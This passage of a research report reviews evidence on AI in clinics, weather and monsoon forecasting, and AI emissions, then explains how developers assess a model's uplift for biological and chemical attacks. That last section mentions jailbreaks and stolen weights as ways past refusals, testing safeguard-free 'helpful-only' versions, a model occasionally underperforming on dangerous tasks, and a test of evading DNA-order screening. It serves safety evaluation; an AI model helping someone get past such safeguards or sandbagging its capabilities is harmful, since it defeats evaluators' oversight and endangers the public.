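| Malnutrition diagnosed in a young child | 0.91 (0.50–1.64) |
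| High patient satisfaction | 1.02 (0.70–1.49) |
| Hospitalization or death | 0.77 (0.30–1.94) |

The diabetes result could mean that clinicians with AI overlooked people at risk. Agweyu and colleagues suggest instead that the tool had already identified some of these patients as having diabetes, which would take them out of the "at risk" category.

The researchers call AI Consult safe because they found no serious harm that it caused. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group went to hospital or died. The researchers acknowledge that, with so few events, the trial could easily have missed a rare harm.

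The model cost about 4 cents per patient, not counting the record system, training and support, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient (4 to 25 cents). The value of such a tool in the net-benefit formula therefore probably depends almost entirely on its effect per use.

### How both results can be true

Unlike the 2025 study, which measured errors in notes, the 2026 trial measured what happened to patients. Many primary care patients have an illness that goes away by itself. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that even much better clinical reasoning may change outcomes only slightly when most patients need little treatment.

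In Penda's data, the physicians found treatment errors in over half of the visits without AI, yet about 96% of those patients who answered the phone felt better eight days later. Most of the errors therefore had no effect that patients noticed in that time, so preventing an eighth of them could not change the outcome much. Some errors do harm later. For example, untreated high blood pressure may cause a stroke in ten years, which a trial that follows patients for 14 days will miss.

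Notes can also improve more than care does. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, and a physician who sees only the notes can't tell whether a clinician forgot to ask a question or asked it but didn't write down the answer.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers drafted a care plan for each of 660 patient visits, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician at the clinic examined and treated the same patients, then graded both plans without being told which was which. No patient received treatment based on the AI's advice.

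The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said in 95% of cases that the AI had helped them provide better care. The physicians who had seen the patients noticed little difference. The share of plans that left out a needed medicine fell by 2.5 percentage points, from 38%, but diagnoses did not improve and the number of useless tests rose. Laboratory results showed that, with AI, the health workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for anemia and urinary infections, and did not detect significantly more cases of any of the three.

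On a selected group of 59 patients, academic physicians who saw only the records found that AI reduced the share of plans with any error by 16 percentage points. The physicians who had treated those patients put the reduction at 4 points, which could be due to chance. Abaluck and colleagues do not assume that the treating physicians were right. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with high blood pressure, and the academics may have known more about the long-term risks. But the study is a good reason to be careful with any result that rests only on graded notes, including both of Penda's.

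### How large a trial would have to be

The Kenyan trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. Suppose AI really lowers treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.6%, which would prevent one failure in five. The standard formula for the number of patients needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if AI makes no difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the benefit if it is real. With these numbers,

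n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0157) / 0.004² ≈ 17,300

This assumes that patients' outcomes are independent, but patients who see the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, so each extra patient adds less information. The trial's planners allowed for this by multiplying the number of patients by 1.5. Doing the same here gives about 26,000 patients per group, or 52,000 in all. The trial had fewer than 5,000 per group.

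Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, which takes only about 2,300 patients per group before allowing for clustering. This was optimistic, because few medical tools halve the failure rate of a whole clinic. If the true fall was to 1.6%, a trial of this size had about a one in five chance of detecting it. The result is therefore fairly good evidence against a large benefit but little evidence for or against a small one.

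Halving the difference between the rates roughly quadruples the number of patients required, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of that difference. Bilal Mateen, a co-author and chief AI officer at PATH, the global health nonprofit that sponsored the trial, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would require about 139,000 people.

Researchers can also choose a more common outcome. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) notes that a measure closely tied to the AI's advice may matter little to patients, while deaths matter most but have many other causes. A sensible compromise might be to enroll only patients with high blood pressure and measure it again after six months. Blood pressure matters to their health, good advice could plausibly lower it, and every patient contributes a reading.

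### When clinicians trust the AI too much

The Penda studies gave clinicians real AI advice, which was mostly good. Other researchers have deliberately added errors to the advice to test whether clinicians notice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those who received correct advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (8 to 20).

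Physicians could choose whether to use the advice, and about 70% in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*. The advice contained an error in every second case, far more than a good tool should make, so the trial measures how vulnerable physicians are to wrong advice, not how much harm AI does in practice. Still, it shows that having a doctor make the final decision is a weak safeguard on its own. The Nigerian health workers had the same problem with real advice. They followed about a third of the AI's recommendations, but were only slightly better than chance at picking those that brought their plans closer to the physician's.

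Warnings about unreliable AI advice can help physicians make better diagnoses. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed cases with advice from ChatGPT that was wrong half the time. Some also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (1.4 to 13.9). The method works only if the other models don't make the same mistake as ChatGPT.

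### What the large rollouts have measured

In January 2026, without waiting for a larger trial, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI launched Horizon1000, a $50 million program to bring AI to clinics in Africa. Africanews' *Rwanda to test AI powered technology in clinics* (2026) reported that the program would start in more than 50 clinics in Rwanda, which has one health worker per 1,000 patients, compared with the global recommendation of four. The goal is to reach 1,000 clinics by 2028 (Cullinan, *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions*, 2026).

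The published figures for Horizon1000 are budgets and targets. Neither partner appears to have released results on clinical errors, patients' health, or even how often clinicians use the tools. That is understandable after less than a year, but funding for AI tools is already growing. In September 2026 the Gates Foundation committed at least $1 billion over two years to AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers (Bishop, 2026, *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*). The foundation's chief executive, Mark Suzman, said that efficiency gains from AI cannot make up for the billions that governments have cut from global health.

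Penda's results may not carry over to Rwanda, where the effect could be larger or smaller. Penda already had regular audits and an older reminder system without AI. Within a year of introducing that system and other quality measures, it had raised adherence to national guidelines from 40% to over 90%. AI may achieve more in a clinic without these measures, as Agweyu and colleagues suggest, or the clinic might get much of the benefit from simple reminders. A tool like AI Consult also needs typed notes. Until recently, nearly all of Rwanda's primary care facilities kept their records on paper, according to Resolve to Save Lives' *How Rwanda is delivering better health outcomes with digital tools* (2026), so installing an electronic record system may take more work than adding the AI tool.

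Wellcome, the Gates Foundation and the Novo Nordisk Foundation have a $60 million initiative to fund locally led studies evaluating health AI in low- and middle-income countries, according to the Borgen Project, an anti-poverty nonprofit.

A rollout on this scale could serve as the missing trial. No program can equip 1,000 clinics on the same day, so it could randomly choose which clinics get the tool first and compare them with those still waiting. This comparison would have to happen before every clinic has the tool. At the Kenyan trial's pace of enrollment, 100 clinics would enroll about 60,000 patients in 12 weeks. Randomizing whole clinics instead of clinicians would require more patients, but 1,000 clinics would provide more than enough.

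Such a program could also test whether AI gives more people timely access to care. Neither Penda study addressed this; both compared a clinician with AI to the same kind of clinician without it. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford physician who was not involved in the trial, told NPR that AI may help most by improving access, for example by drafting notes so that clinicians can see more patients.

### Signs of a failing deployment

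Ignored alerts are the easiest warning sign to measure, because the software can count the visits that end with an unresolved red alert. At Penda, the average fell by about half, but the clinicians with the most unresolved alerts got worse again toward the end of the study, so the average can hide a problem. Falling use is a related warning sign. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* recorded a steady decline in use over four weeks in a hospital emergency department.

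A low count of ignored alerts doesn't prove success, however. In the Kenyan trial, the expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them safe and appropriate, but 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 20% of cases and ignored it in 23%, and the panel thought that 72% of their decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. If managers reward staff for clearing red alerts, staff will follow more of the bad advice as well as more of the good. Monitoring teams should therefore regularly review a sample of alerts and count separately the good advice that clinicians rejected and the bad advice that they accepted.

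Loss of skill is harder to see while the tool is running. Early evidence from Penda suggests that skills may improve instead. Among clinicians who saw the alerts, the share of visits in which the AI's first check of some part of the notes came back red fell from 45% to 35%. It stayed at 45–50% among the others. The clinicians who saw alerts may have become better at their work or learned what to write to avoid an alert. Neither Penda study tested how they would do without the tool after a year or more. A clinic could test this by switching the alerts to shadow mode on a few randomly chosen days and having physicians who examine the same patients grade the clinicians' decisions.

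An overall accuracy figure can hide poor performance in local languages. A Kenyan doctor's AI note-taker may work well with one patient and fail with the next, who has a different accent or switches languages mid-sentence. The Star's *The test African health AI keeps failing* (2026) describes such a failure and presents a speech model from Intron Health, trained on recordings of contributors from 29 African countries, as a better choice. AI Consult avoids part of the problem because clinicians type the notes themselves. A program that relies on speech or talks to patients directly should report a separate error rate for each language.

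Models and guidelines also go out of date. Both Penda studies used GPT-4o, and OpenAI already had stronger models by the time Korom and colleagues wrote up their results. Clinicians complained that the tool did not follow current Kenyan guidelines on conditions such as meningitis and heart attacks. Penda designed AI Consult to make switching models easy, but a new model may raise different alerts and make different mistakes. Before each switch, a clinic can run the new model in shadow mode on the same visits as the old one and have physicians review the cases where their outputs differ.

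## Using AI for weather, climate and energy

AI can be used to forecast the weather, help people adapt to climate change, and cut the emissions that cause it. The evidence is by far the strongest for forecasting, where nearly all the gains come from specialized models. General-purpose models can help with the work around a forecast, such as writing analysis code or explaining the forecast in a farmer's language, but few people have measured how much this adds. The evidence on cutting emissions consists mostly of scenarios.

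### How a learned weather model works

A conventional weather model uses a supercomputer to solve the equations that govern the movement of air, heat and moisture. A learned model estimates from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, describe such a model, WeatherNext Cyclones from Google DeepMind. It covers the globe with a grid of points about 28 km apart and keeps track of 84 quantities, such as temperature and wind at various heights. Each step moves the atmosphere forward by six hours:

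next state = f(current state, state six hours earlier, random noise)

DeepMind trained f, a neural network, to predict past weather. To make a forecast, the model starts from the latest state of the atmosphere and feeds each prediction back in as the next input, taking 60 steps for a 15-day forecast. The noise makes each run slightly different, so many runs produce a range of scenarios, called an ensemble. If 300 of 1,000 scenarios bring hurricane-force winds to a town, the forecast probability of those winds there is 30%.

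A hurricane's strength is hard to predict on a 28 km grid, which blurs the storm's strongest winds. DeepMind therefore also trained the model on a database of nearly 5,000 past storms. The database is only about 10 megabytes, compared with 20 terabytes of weather records, but training on it taught the model to infer a storm's strength from the surrounding weather. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) calls it an open question how the model does this so well from such coarse data.

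The model still depends on conventional forecasting because its starting state comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which combines observations with a physics-based model. This dependence also causes a delay of about six and a half hours. WeatherNext 3, a newer version, takes in some satellite data to shorten the delay, according to Ars Technica's *Update to Google's AI weather model improves forecast accuracy* (2026).

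Researchers have to test a model on years outside its training data to score it fairly. Alet and colleagues chose their model's design using storms from 2022, then tested it on storms from 2023 to 2025, each time training only on earlier years. They measured the distance between the predicted and actual centers of each storm. They counted a forecast only if every model in the comparison had made one for the same storm and time, because leaving out difficult storms could otherwise improve a model's average.

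### Hurricane forecasts in 2026

In the tests on 2023 and 2024, the model's five-day forecasts missed a storm's position by 230 km on average, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's conventional ensemble, the leading system for storm tracks. The ensemble's average error stays within 230 km only up to about 3.75 days ahead, so the new model gives forecasters the same accuracy about 30 hours earlier. Its three-day forecasts of wind speed were 3.75 knots more accurate than those of HAFS, a specialized American hurricane model.

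Sudden strengthening of storms is still hard to predict. Alet and colleagues scored forecasts of storms that gain at least 30 knots in a day by dividing the number of correct warnings by the total of correct warnings, false alarms and missed events. The best score rose from just under 0.3 to 0.5, which means there are still as many false alarms and misses combined as correct warnings.

In Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), the meteorologist Michael Lowry compared the DeepMind model's performance under working conditions in the 2026 season with the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center. He used figures up to September 6 for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. The model's track forecasts were up to 30% better at five days. Its forecasts of storm strength were about as accurate as the official ones, and the most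 accurate came from the center's own HCCA, which blends several models and corrects their biases. The figures come from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center and a co-author of the DeepMind paper.

The center's forecasters had been using AI models since June 2025 but still did worse than one of their own tools, partly because they accept some loss of accuracy to keep the forecast steady. A county deciding whether to evacuate can do little with a forecast that changes direction every six hours. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii, the DeepMind model had the lowest average track error but jumped back and forth between runs, while the official forecast moved gradually east. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

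Dan Brown, the center's operations chief, makes a similar case for human judgment in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP. He says that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next, and that an algorithm does not use live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure. That is a good reason to keep forecasters, but a gap of 30% at five days suggests that they should give the model more weight at that range. Alet and colleagues also found that when they added their model to the average of other models that forecasters use as a guide, the best weight for it was often much larger than an equal share. With that weight, the average track error fell by 28% and the intensity error by 6%.

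Before Hurricane Isaias hit Florida in October, conventional models first predicted landfall in southeastern Louisiana, while the DeepMind model predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start, according to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026). One storm proves little, and other AI models have done much worse. Lowry writes that ECMWF's AI model predicted storm strength in 2025 less accurately than simple historical averages would have. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes a fix that, according to Lowry, cut the error to a third when ECMWF applied it to past storms.

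Nobody knows how many lives or homes these forecasts have saved. DeepMind says its model helped the center warn Jamaica about Hurricane Melissa in 2025, but there is no comparison with what people would have done without it. Alet and colleagues instead calculate what a forecast is worth to someone deciding whether to pay for protection. If shutting a port costs $1 million and prevents a $200 million loss, the port should shut whenever the chance of a direct hit is above 0.5%. An ensemble of 50 scenarios cannot measure a chance that small, because the lowest probability above zero it can give is 2%. DeepMind now runs 1,000 scenarios for each storm, which can give probabilities as low as 0.1%.

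### Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

Indian farmers must decide every year when to sow. If they sow at the first rain and a dry spell follows, the crop may fail, but waiting shortens the growing season. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry texted farmers the chances that lasting rain would begin locally in each of the coming weeks. The messages went out in five languages to 38,845,214 farmers in 13 states, according to IANS's *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods*.

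The forecast combined more than a century of rain-gauge records with two specialized AI models. ECMWF's AIFS learns entirely from data, while Google's NeuralGCM combines physical equations with a neural network. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) had tested six AI models and a conventional one on past monsoons. Up to 15 days ahead, most of them predicted the start of the rains about two days more accurately than the historical average date. At 16 to 30 days, most were only as accurate as that date, or less accurate.

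*Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*, the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth's announcement of the program, says that the two chosen models "consistently outperformed" other AI and conventional models. But Masiwal and colleagues found that no model was consistently best, and they had data from too few monsoons to rank the models reliably. ECMWF's conventional model was among those that stayed useful for about three weeks. The AI models have a clearer advantage in cost, because they can run on a desktop computer. A poorer country's weather service can therefore test them on decades of its own records and adapt the forecast to local needs.

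A forecast also has to tell farmers something they don't already know. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, point out that a farmer can see whether the rains have started. In one region, historical records give a 9% chance that they start in the week after June 26. But in most years they have already started by then. If they have not, the chance is

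P(start next week | not started yet) = P(start next week) / P(not started yet) ≈ 0.09 / 0.21 ≈ 42%

Beyond one week, the AI models alone did not reliably beat this simple calculation, so Aitken and colleagues blended the two. Their statistical model gives a predicted wet spell more weight at times of year when lasting rain is likely, and relies on the AI models more for next week than for next month.

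They measured accuracy mainly with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, counted as 1 if the rains came that week and 0 if they did not. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the rains come and 0.49 if they don't, so lower is better. In 2025 the blend scored about 20% better than the historical averages, partly because the averages did badly that year. The monsoon arrived early in the south and then stalled for more than two weeks, which the AI models predicted. From 2000 to 2024, the improvement was 5–10%.

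Some messages came too late to warn farmers. Aitken and colleagues divided the area into two-degree squares, each over 200 km across, and 28 of these received forecasts. In seven of the 28, lasting rain had begun before the first message went out. The accuracy figures leave out these late forecasts, which makes sense for judging the model.

### What farmers did with the forecasts

After the 2025 messages, government call centers phoned farmers in two states, and 31–52% said they had adjusted their planting, mostly by changing when they prepared the land and sowed. The survey had no comparison group, and some farmers may have told a government caller what they thought the government wanted to hear.

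An earlier randomized trial provides better evidence. In *The value of forecasts*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues assigned 250 villages in the state of Telangana to receive a monsoon forecast, crop insurance or neither. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research produced the forecast about 40 days ahead, without the AI models used in 2025. In tests on the past fifty years, it was right about 73% of the time, according to J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty programs.

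The forecast was for an average monsoon. About a third of farmers had expected the rains earlier, so this was bad news for them, and they cultivated 22% less land and spent 30% less on fertilizer than similar farmers without the forecast. Another third had expected the rains later, and they cultivated 15% more land and spent over a third more on their crops. If the groups were equal in size and the last third changed nothing, the land cultivated fell by only about 2% on average, so a trial that measured only averages would have missed almost all of the effect.

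The effects on income were mixed. Burlig and colleagues report that farmers who got bad news had lower farm profits, but they halved their debts, earned more from other businesses, and ended up with over $560 more in net savings. Those who got good news produced 22% more, but their average profit did not clearly change. The poorest farmers' profits rose the most.

Aitken and colleagues argue that one season's profits cannot show whether a forecast was worth having. A farmer who hears that a dry spell is likely may sensibly buy hardy seed with a lower yield, and will earn less if the dry spell never comes. The researchers prefer to measure whether farmers change their decisions. Their point about a single season is fair, but changed decisions show that a forecast helped only if the forecast was accurate and farmers understood it. A trial over ten monsoons could also measure income.

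The Telangana results may also not apply to the 2025 program. A farmer who gets a forecast 40 days ahead can still rent land or choose another crop, but the AI forecast was most accurate one week ahead, when many farmers have already bought their seed. Its main benefit may therefore be better timing, which would fit the changes farmers described in the phone survey.

Michael Kremer, an economist who helped lead the program, says that it likely earned farmers more than $100 for each dollar the government invested. His estimate isn't absurd, because text messages are so cheap. If the program cost 5 cents per farmer (an invented figure) and 40% of farmers changed something, each of those who did would need to gain only $12.50 on average for the benefits to reach $100 per dollar. Here too, nobody has measured the effect per use in the net-benefit formula.

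### What a language model could add

Someone has to turn a weather model's numbers into advice. In 2025 the nonprofit PxD did this and tested the wording of the messages with farmers. India's government also has a voice chatbot, Kisan e-Mitra, which answers farmers' questions about topics such as farm payments and crop insurance. Evidence Action's *AI Access Initiative supports Telangana's AI weather advisory for farmers* describes the state's plan to send advice in the local language in 2026 as text, voice notes and images. Voice notes could reach farmers who cannot read a text message.

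A language model could make such advice more personal. The right response to a 30% chance of a dry spell depends on whether a farmer has irrigation, savings and drought-tolerant seed. The ministry does not know these things, but a chatbot could ask. It would have to pass on the probability unchanged. If it turned "30%" into "no dry spell expected", a farmer who could not afford to lose a crop would not know about the risk. A state could test the chatbot by giving it to a random half of its villages along with the messages, and comparing what farmers in the two halves plant.

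A language model can write most of the code that a weather service with few programmers would need to repeat the Indian tests elsewhere. The code has to download forecasts for dozens of past seasons, use the daily rainfall in them to work out when the rains start in each place, and compare those dates with rain-gauge records. Mistakes are easy to overlook, because a program with the wrong definition of a dry spell still produces believable dates. The service should first check the code on a few seasons for which its staff have worked out the dates by hand.

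### AI's own emissions and the savings attributed to it

AI can also cut emissions directly, for example by adjusting a building's heating to the weather, finding gas leaks or predicting how much power a wind farm will produce. Specialized software does most of this work. But the data centers behind AI use a lot of electricity. The International Energy Agency estimates that data centers of all kinds used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and projects that they will use about 1,000 in 2030.

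The world's power plants emit roughly 0.45 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, so generating 485 terawatt-hours emits about 220 million tonnes. For comparison, the IEA estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that existing AI applications could cut emissions by about 1,400 million tonnes in 2035 if industry, transport and buildings adopted them widely.

| | Million tonnes of CO₂ per year | Kind of figure |
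|---|---|---|
| All data centers, 2025 | 220 | Estimated electricity use × average emissions |
| All data centers, 2030 | 450 | Projected electricity use × today's average emissions |
| Savings from AI, 2035 | 1,400 | Scenario that assumes wide adoption |

These figures are all estimates, but the first describes something that has already happened, while the last depends on choices that millions of companies and households have yet to make. The IEA warned that nothing currently ensures such wide adoption. Less than about a third of those savings would not offset the data centers' projected emissions in 2030.

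The comparison overstates AI's emissions because data centers also run email, video and banking. It also assumes that electricity gets no cleaner, which may be about right for new American data centers. According to an analysis by the research firm Cleanview, cited by AFP, natural gas will power most of those now planned, and an efficient gas plant emits around 0.4 kg of CO2 per kilowatt-hour. But the table leaves out the emissions from making chips and constructing buildings.

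A more basic objection is that efficiency can increase total use, which economists call the rebound effect. If AI makes deliveries cheaper, people may order more of them, and an oil company can use AI to pump more oil at a lower cost. Suppose companies adopt half of the applications in the IEA's scenario, and extra use cancels 30% of the savings. Then

1,400 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.3) = 490 million tonnes

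which is barely more than the data centers' projected emissions.

The usual reply is that increased use rarely cancels all the energy savings. An office with a lower heating bill does not heat its rooms beyond a comfortable temperature. The weather centre ECMWF says that its AI model uses about 1,000 times less energy per forecast than its conventional one. If a weather service switched to such a model and ran 1,000 scenarios instead of 50, as DeepMind has done, it would still use only 2% as much energy as before. This excludes the energy for training the model, but a service can use a trained model for years.

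The reply is weaker for general-purpose AI, because demand has grown faster than efficiency. In either case, a carbon tax would limit the rebound by making extra use more expensive, and a cap on emissions would limit it by requiring cuts elsewhere. Since a good weather model can run on a desktop computer, its benefits do little to justify the electricity that chatbots use. A company that wants to count AI's climate benefits against its language models' emissions should show savings that those same models produced.

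## Assessing whether a model could help someone cause serious harm

Before a developer releases a new model, it has to find out how much the model could help someone who wants to do serious harm. The ideal experiment would give the model to a random half of a group of would-be attackers and count the attacks that succeed. Nobody can run it, so assessors test harmless stand-ins for parts of an attack and estimate the rest. The strongest models now beat experts on written biology tests, and Anthropic thinks its own could significantly help a well-funded attacker. In the largest published trial of beginners in a real laboratory, AI made no clear difference to how many participants finished the work, but they used models from mid-2025.

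### Describing the attacker and the steps

An assessment starts with a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they want to achieve and what steps they would have to complete. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, describes two kinds of attacker in biology and chemistry. One is a person or group with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who wants to make a known weapon. The other is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities that wants to develop a new weapon with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. A model could help one kind of attacker much more than the other, so assessors have to test for each separately.

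The assessor then divides the attack into steps, such as planning, getting materials, laboratory work and using the weapon, and looks for the steps where people now fail. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all of them is

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the chance of completing one step. Suppose an amateur's chances at four steps are 90%, 50%, 50% and 2% (invented numbers). The chance of completing the attack is then 0.45%. A model that makes the easiest step certain raises this only to 0.5%, while one that raises the hardest step from 2% to 10% raises it to 2.25%, five times as much as before. Real steps are not independent, because a skilled person does better at all of them and a patient one can try again. But the formula explains why a model can answer thousands of questions correctly and still add little danger, if the answers don't help with a step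 at which people fail.

### Turning the safeguards off

Assessors usually test a version of the model without its safeguards, because they might otherwise mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. An attacker might later get past the refusal with a jailbreak or by stealing the model's weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes tests on an earlier "helpful-only" version, from which the company had removed the safeguards.

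Even the helpful-only version, which has its safeguards turned off, occasionally refused a dangerous biology task or underperformed on one. Anthropic also suspects that some of the weaknesses its testers found are more pronounced in this version than in the finished model. Turning off the safeguards can therefore make a model look less capable than it is, so a careful assessor tests both versions.

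### Question sets and computer tasks

The easiest test to run is a set of difficult questions. One example is the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virus research, often with images. Experts answer about 22% of it correctly, while Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. SecureBio, an independent organization that tests models for biological risks, reported a score of about 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

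A very low score is good evidence that a model is safe, because bad answers are of little help to someone trying to cause harm. A high score is much weaker evidence of danger, because knowing the answers may not be the hard part of causing harm. Small differences between models' scores mean little. When Anthropic updated its version of the test, Claude Mythos 5's score rose from 56% to 59% and Claude Opus 5's fell from 59% to 55%, which reversed their order.

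Longer computer tasks come closer to real research. In one, the model receives measurements of how well some RNA sequences work, predicts how well others will work and designs better ones. The data are unpublished, so the model can't have memorized the answers. Mythos 5.1's average prediction score was above the 90th percentile of 57 human specialists, and one of its eight attempts scored higher than the best specialist.

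The model may be able to do even better. An independent analysis, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (CB stands for chemical and biological), points out that the model was limited to about $50 worth of text, while the human specialists had two to three hours, which would cost $300–750 at the wages the review assumes. An attacker could spend more and let the model work for longer.

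Automated grading can also fail. One of Anthropic's tests measures whether a model can get dangerous DNA orders past the security checks of companies that make DNA. The grading may accept designs that would not work and reject some that would, so Anthropic plans to stop using the test.

These tests measure what the model can do alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested how much models help beginners. The beginners worked on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, some with AI and some with only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four task sets the experts tried. The models alone often did better than the beginners using them, so the beginners weren't getting all the help the models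 could give.

### Expert red-teaming and tabletop exercises

In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers and try to get dangerous help from the model. Anthropic asks them to rate the uplift from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that few experts in the world could offer). Biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median score of 2, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in their knowledge of neighboring fields. Two of the three chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it a 0, so their average score is not very informative.

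The experts' descriptions are more informative than their scores. Mythos 5.1 proposed overly optimistic plans and dismissed practical obstacles until challenged. Some of its figures were guesses, and some were wrong by a factor of ten. People who knew how to question the model tended to catch these mistakes, while others built on them. This pattern, which a question set cannot reveal, suggests that an expert attacker would gain more from the model than an amateur would.

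In a tabletop exercise, a team plans a task without doing any laboratory work. Anthropic paired five PhD-level biologists with people skilled at using language models and gave the teams 16 hours to plan a defense against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams had a specialist in plant diseases and three had a general microbiologist. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and one generalist team beat a specialist team on every measure.

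Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. That is weak evidence, because no team had to work without it. Users can also overestimate how much AI helps them, as the health workers in Nigeria seem to have done.

### A randomized trial in the laboratory

A randomized uplift trial measures the difference directly. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that resembled the work of producing a virus. Staff gave them safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions on how to reach it.

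The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The people who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three central tasks. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have made success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

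The interval is so wide because the work was much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40% with AI and 19% without it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 69% managed to grow cells, compared with 55% in the other group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group also reached the intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, in 21 of 22 cases. An analysis of all the tasks together, which the researchers added after seeing the results, suggests that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

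This is far below the fourfold gain that Zhang and colleagues measured on computer tasks. Some of the gap comes from the limits of what text can teach. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. The models also made mistakes that beginners couldn't spot. In a task that involved joining pieces of DNA, they often recommended the wrong sequences and supplies.

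Much stronger models have come out since the trial. Participants started with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and had GPT-5 for only the last two weeks. A year later, Claude was running protein-design campaigns with hardly any human help, so wrong DNA sequences are probably much less of a problem now. Poor manual skill in the lab may be as much of a problem as before. Repeating the trial with 2026 models would show how much has changed. The new trial would preferably have more participants or easier tasks, so that more than a handful of people succeed.

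### The thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI

After testing, the developer compares the results with its capability thresholds. Anthropic's current policy has been in force since July 8, 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. In summary, the thresholds for biology and cybersecurity are:

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology and chemistry | CB-1: significantly helps people with a basic technical background make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | CB-2: can replace the world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new catastrophic weapon |
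| OpenAI, biology and chemistry | High: gives people with a basic relevant background meaningful help in creating a known threat | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process without human intervention |
| Anthropic, cybersecurity | None in the Responsible Scaling Policy | None in the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | High: removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Critical: can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step |

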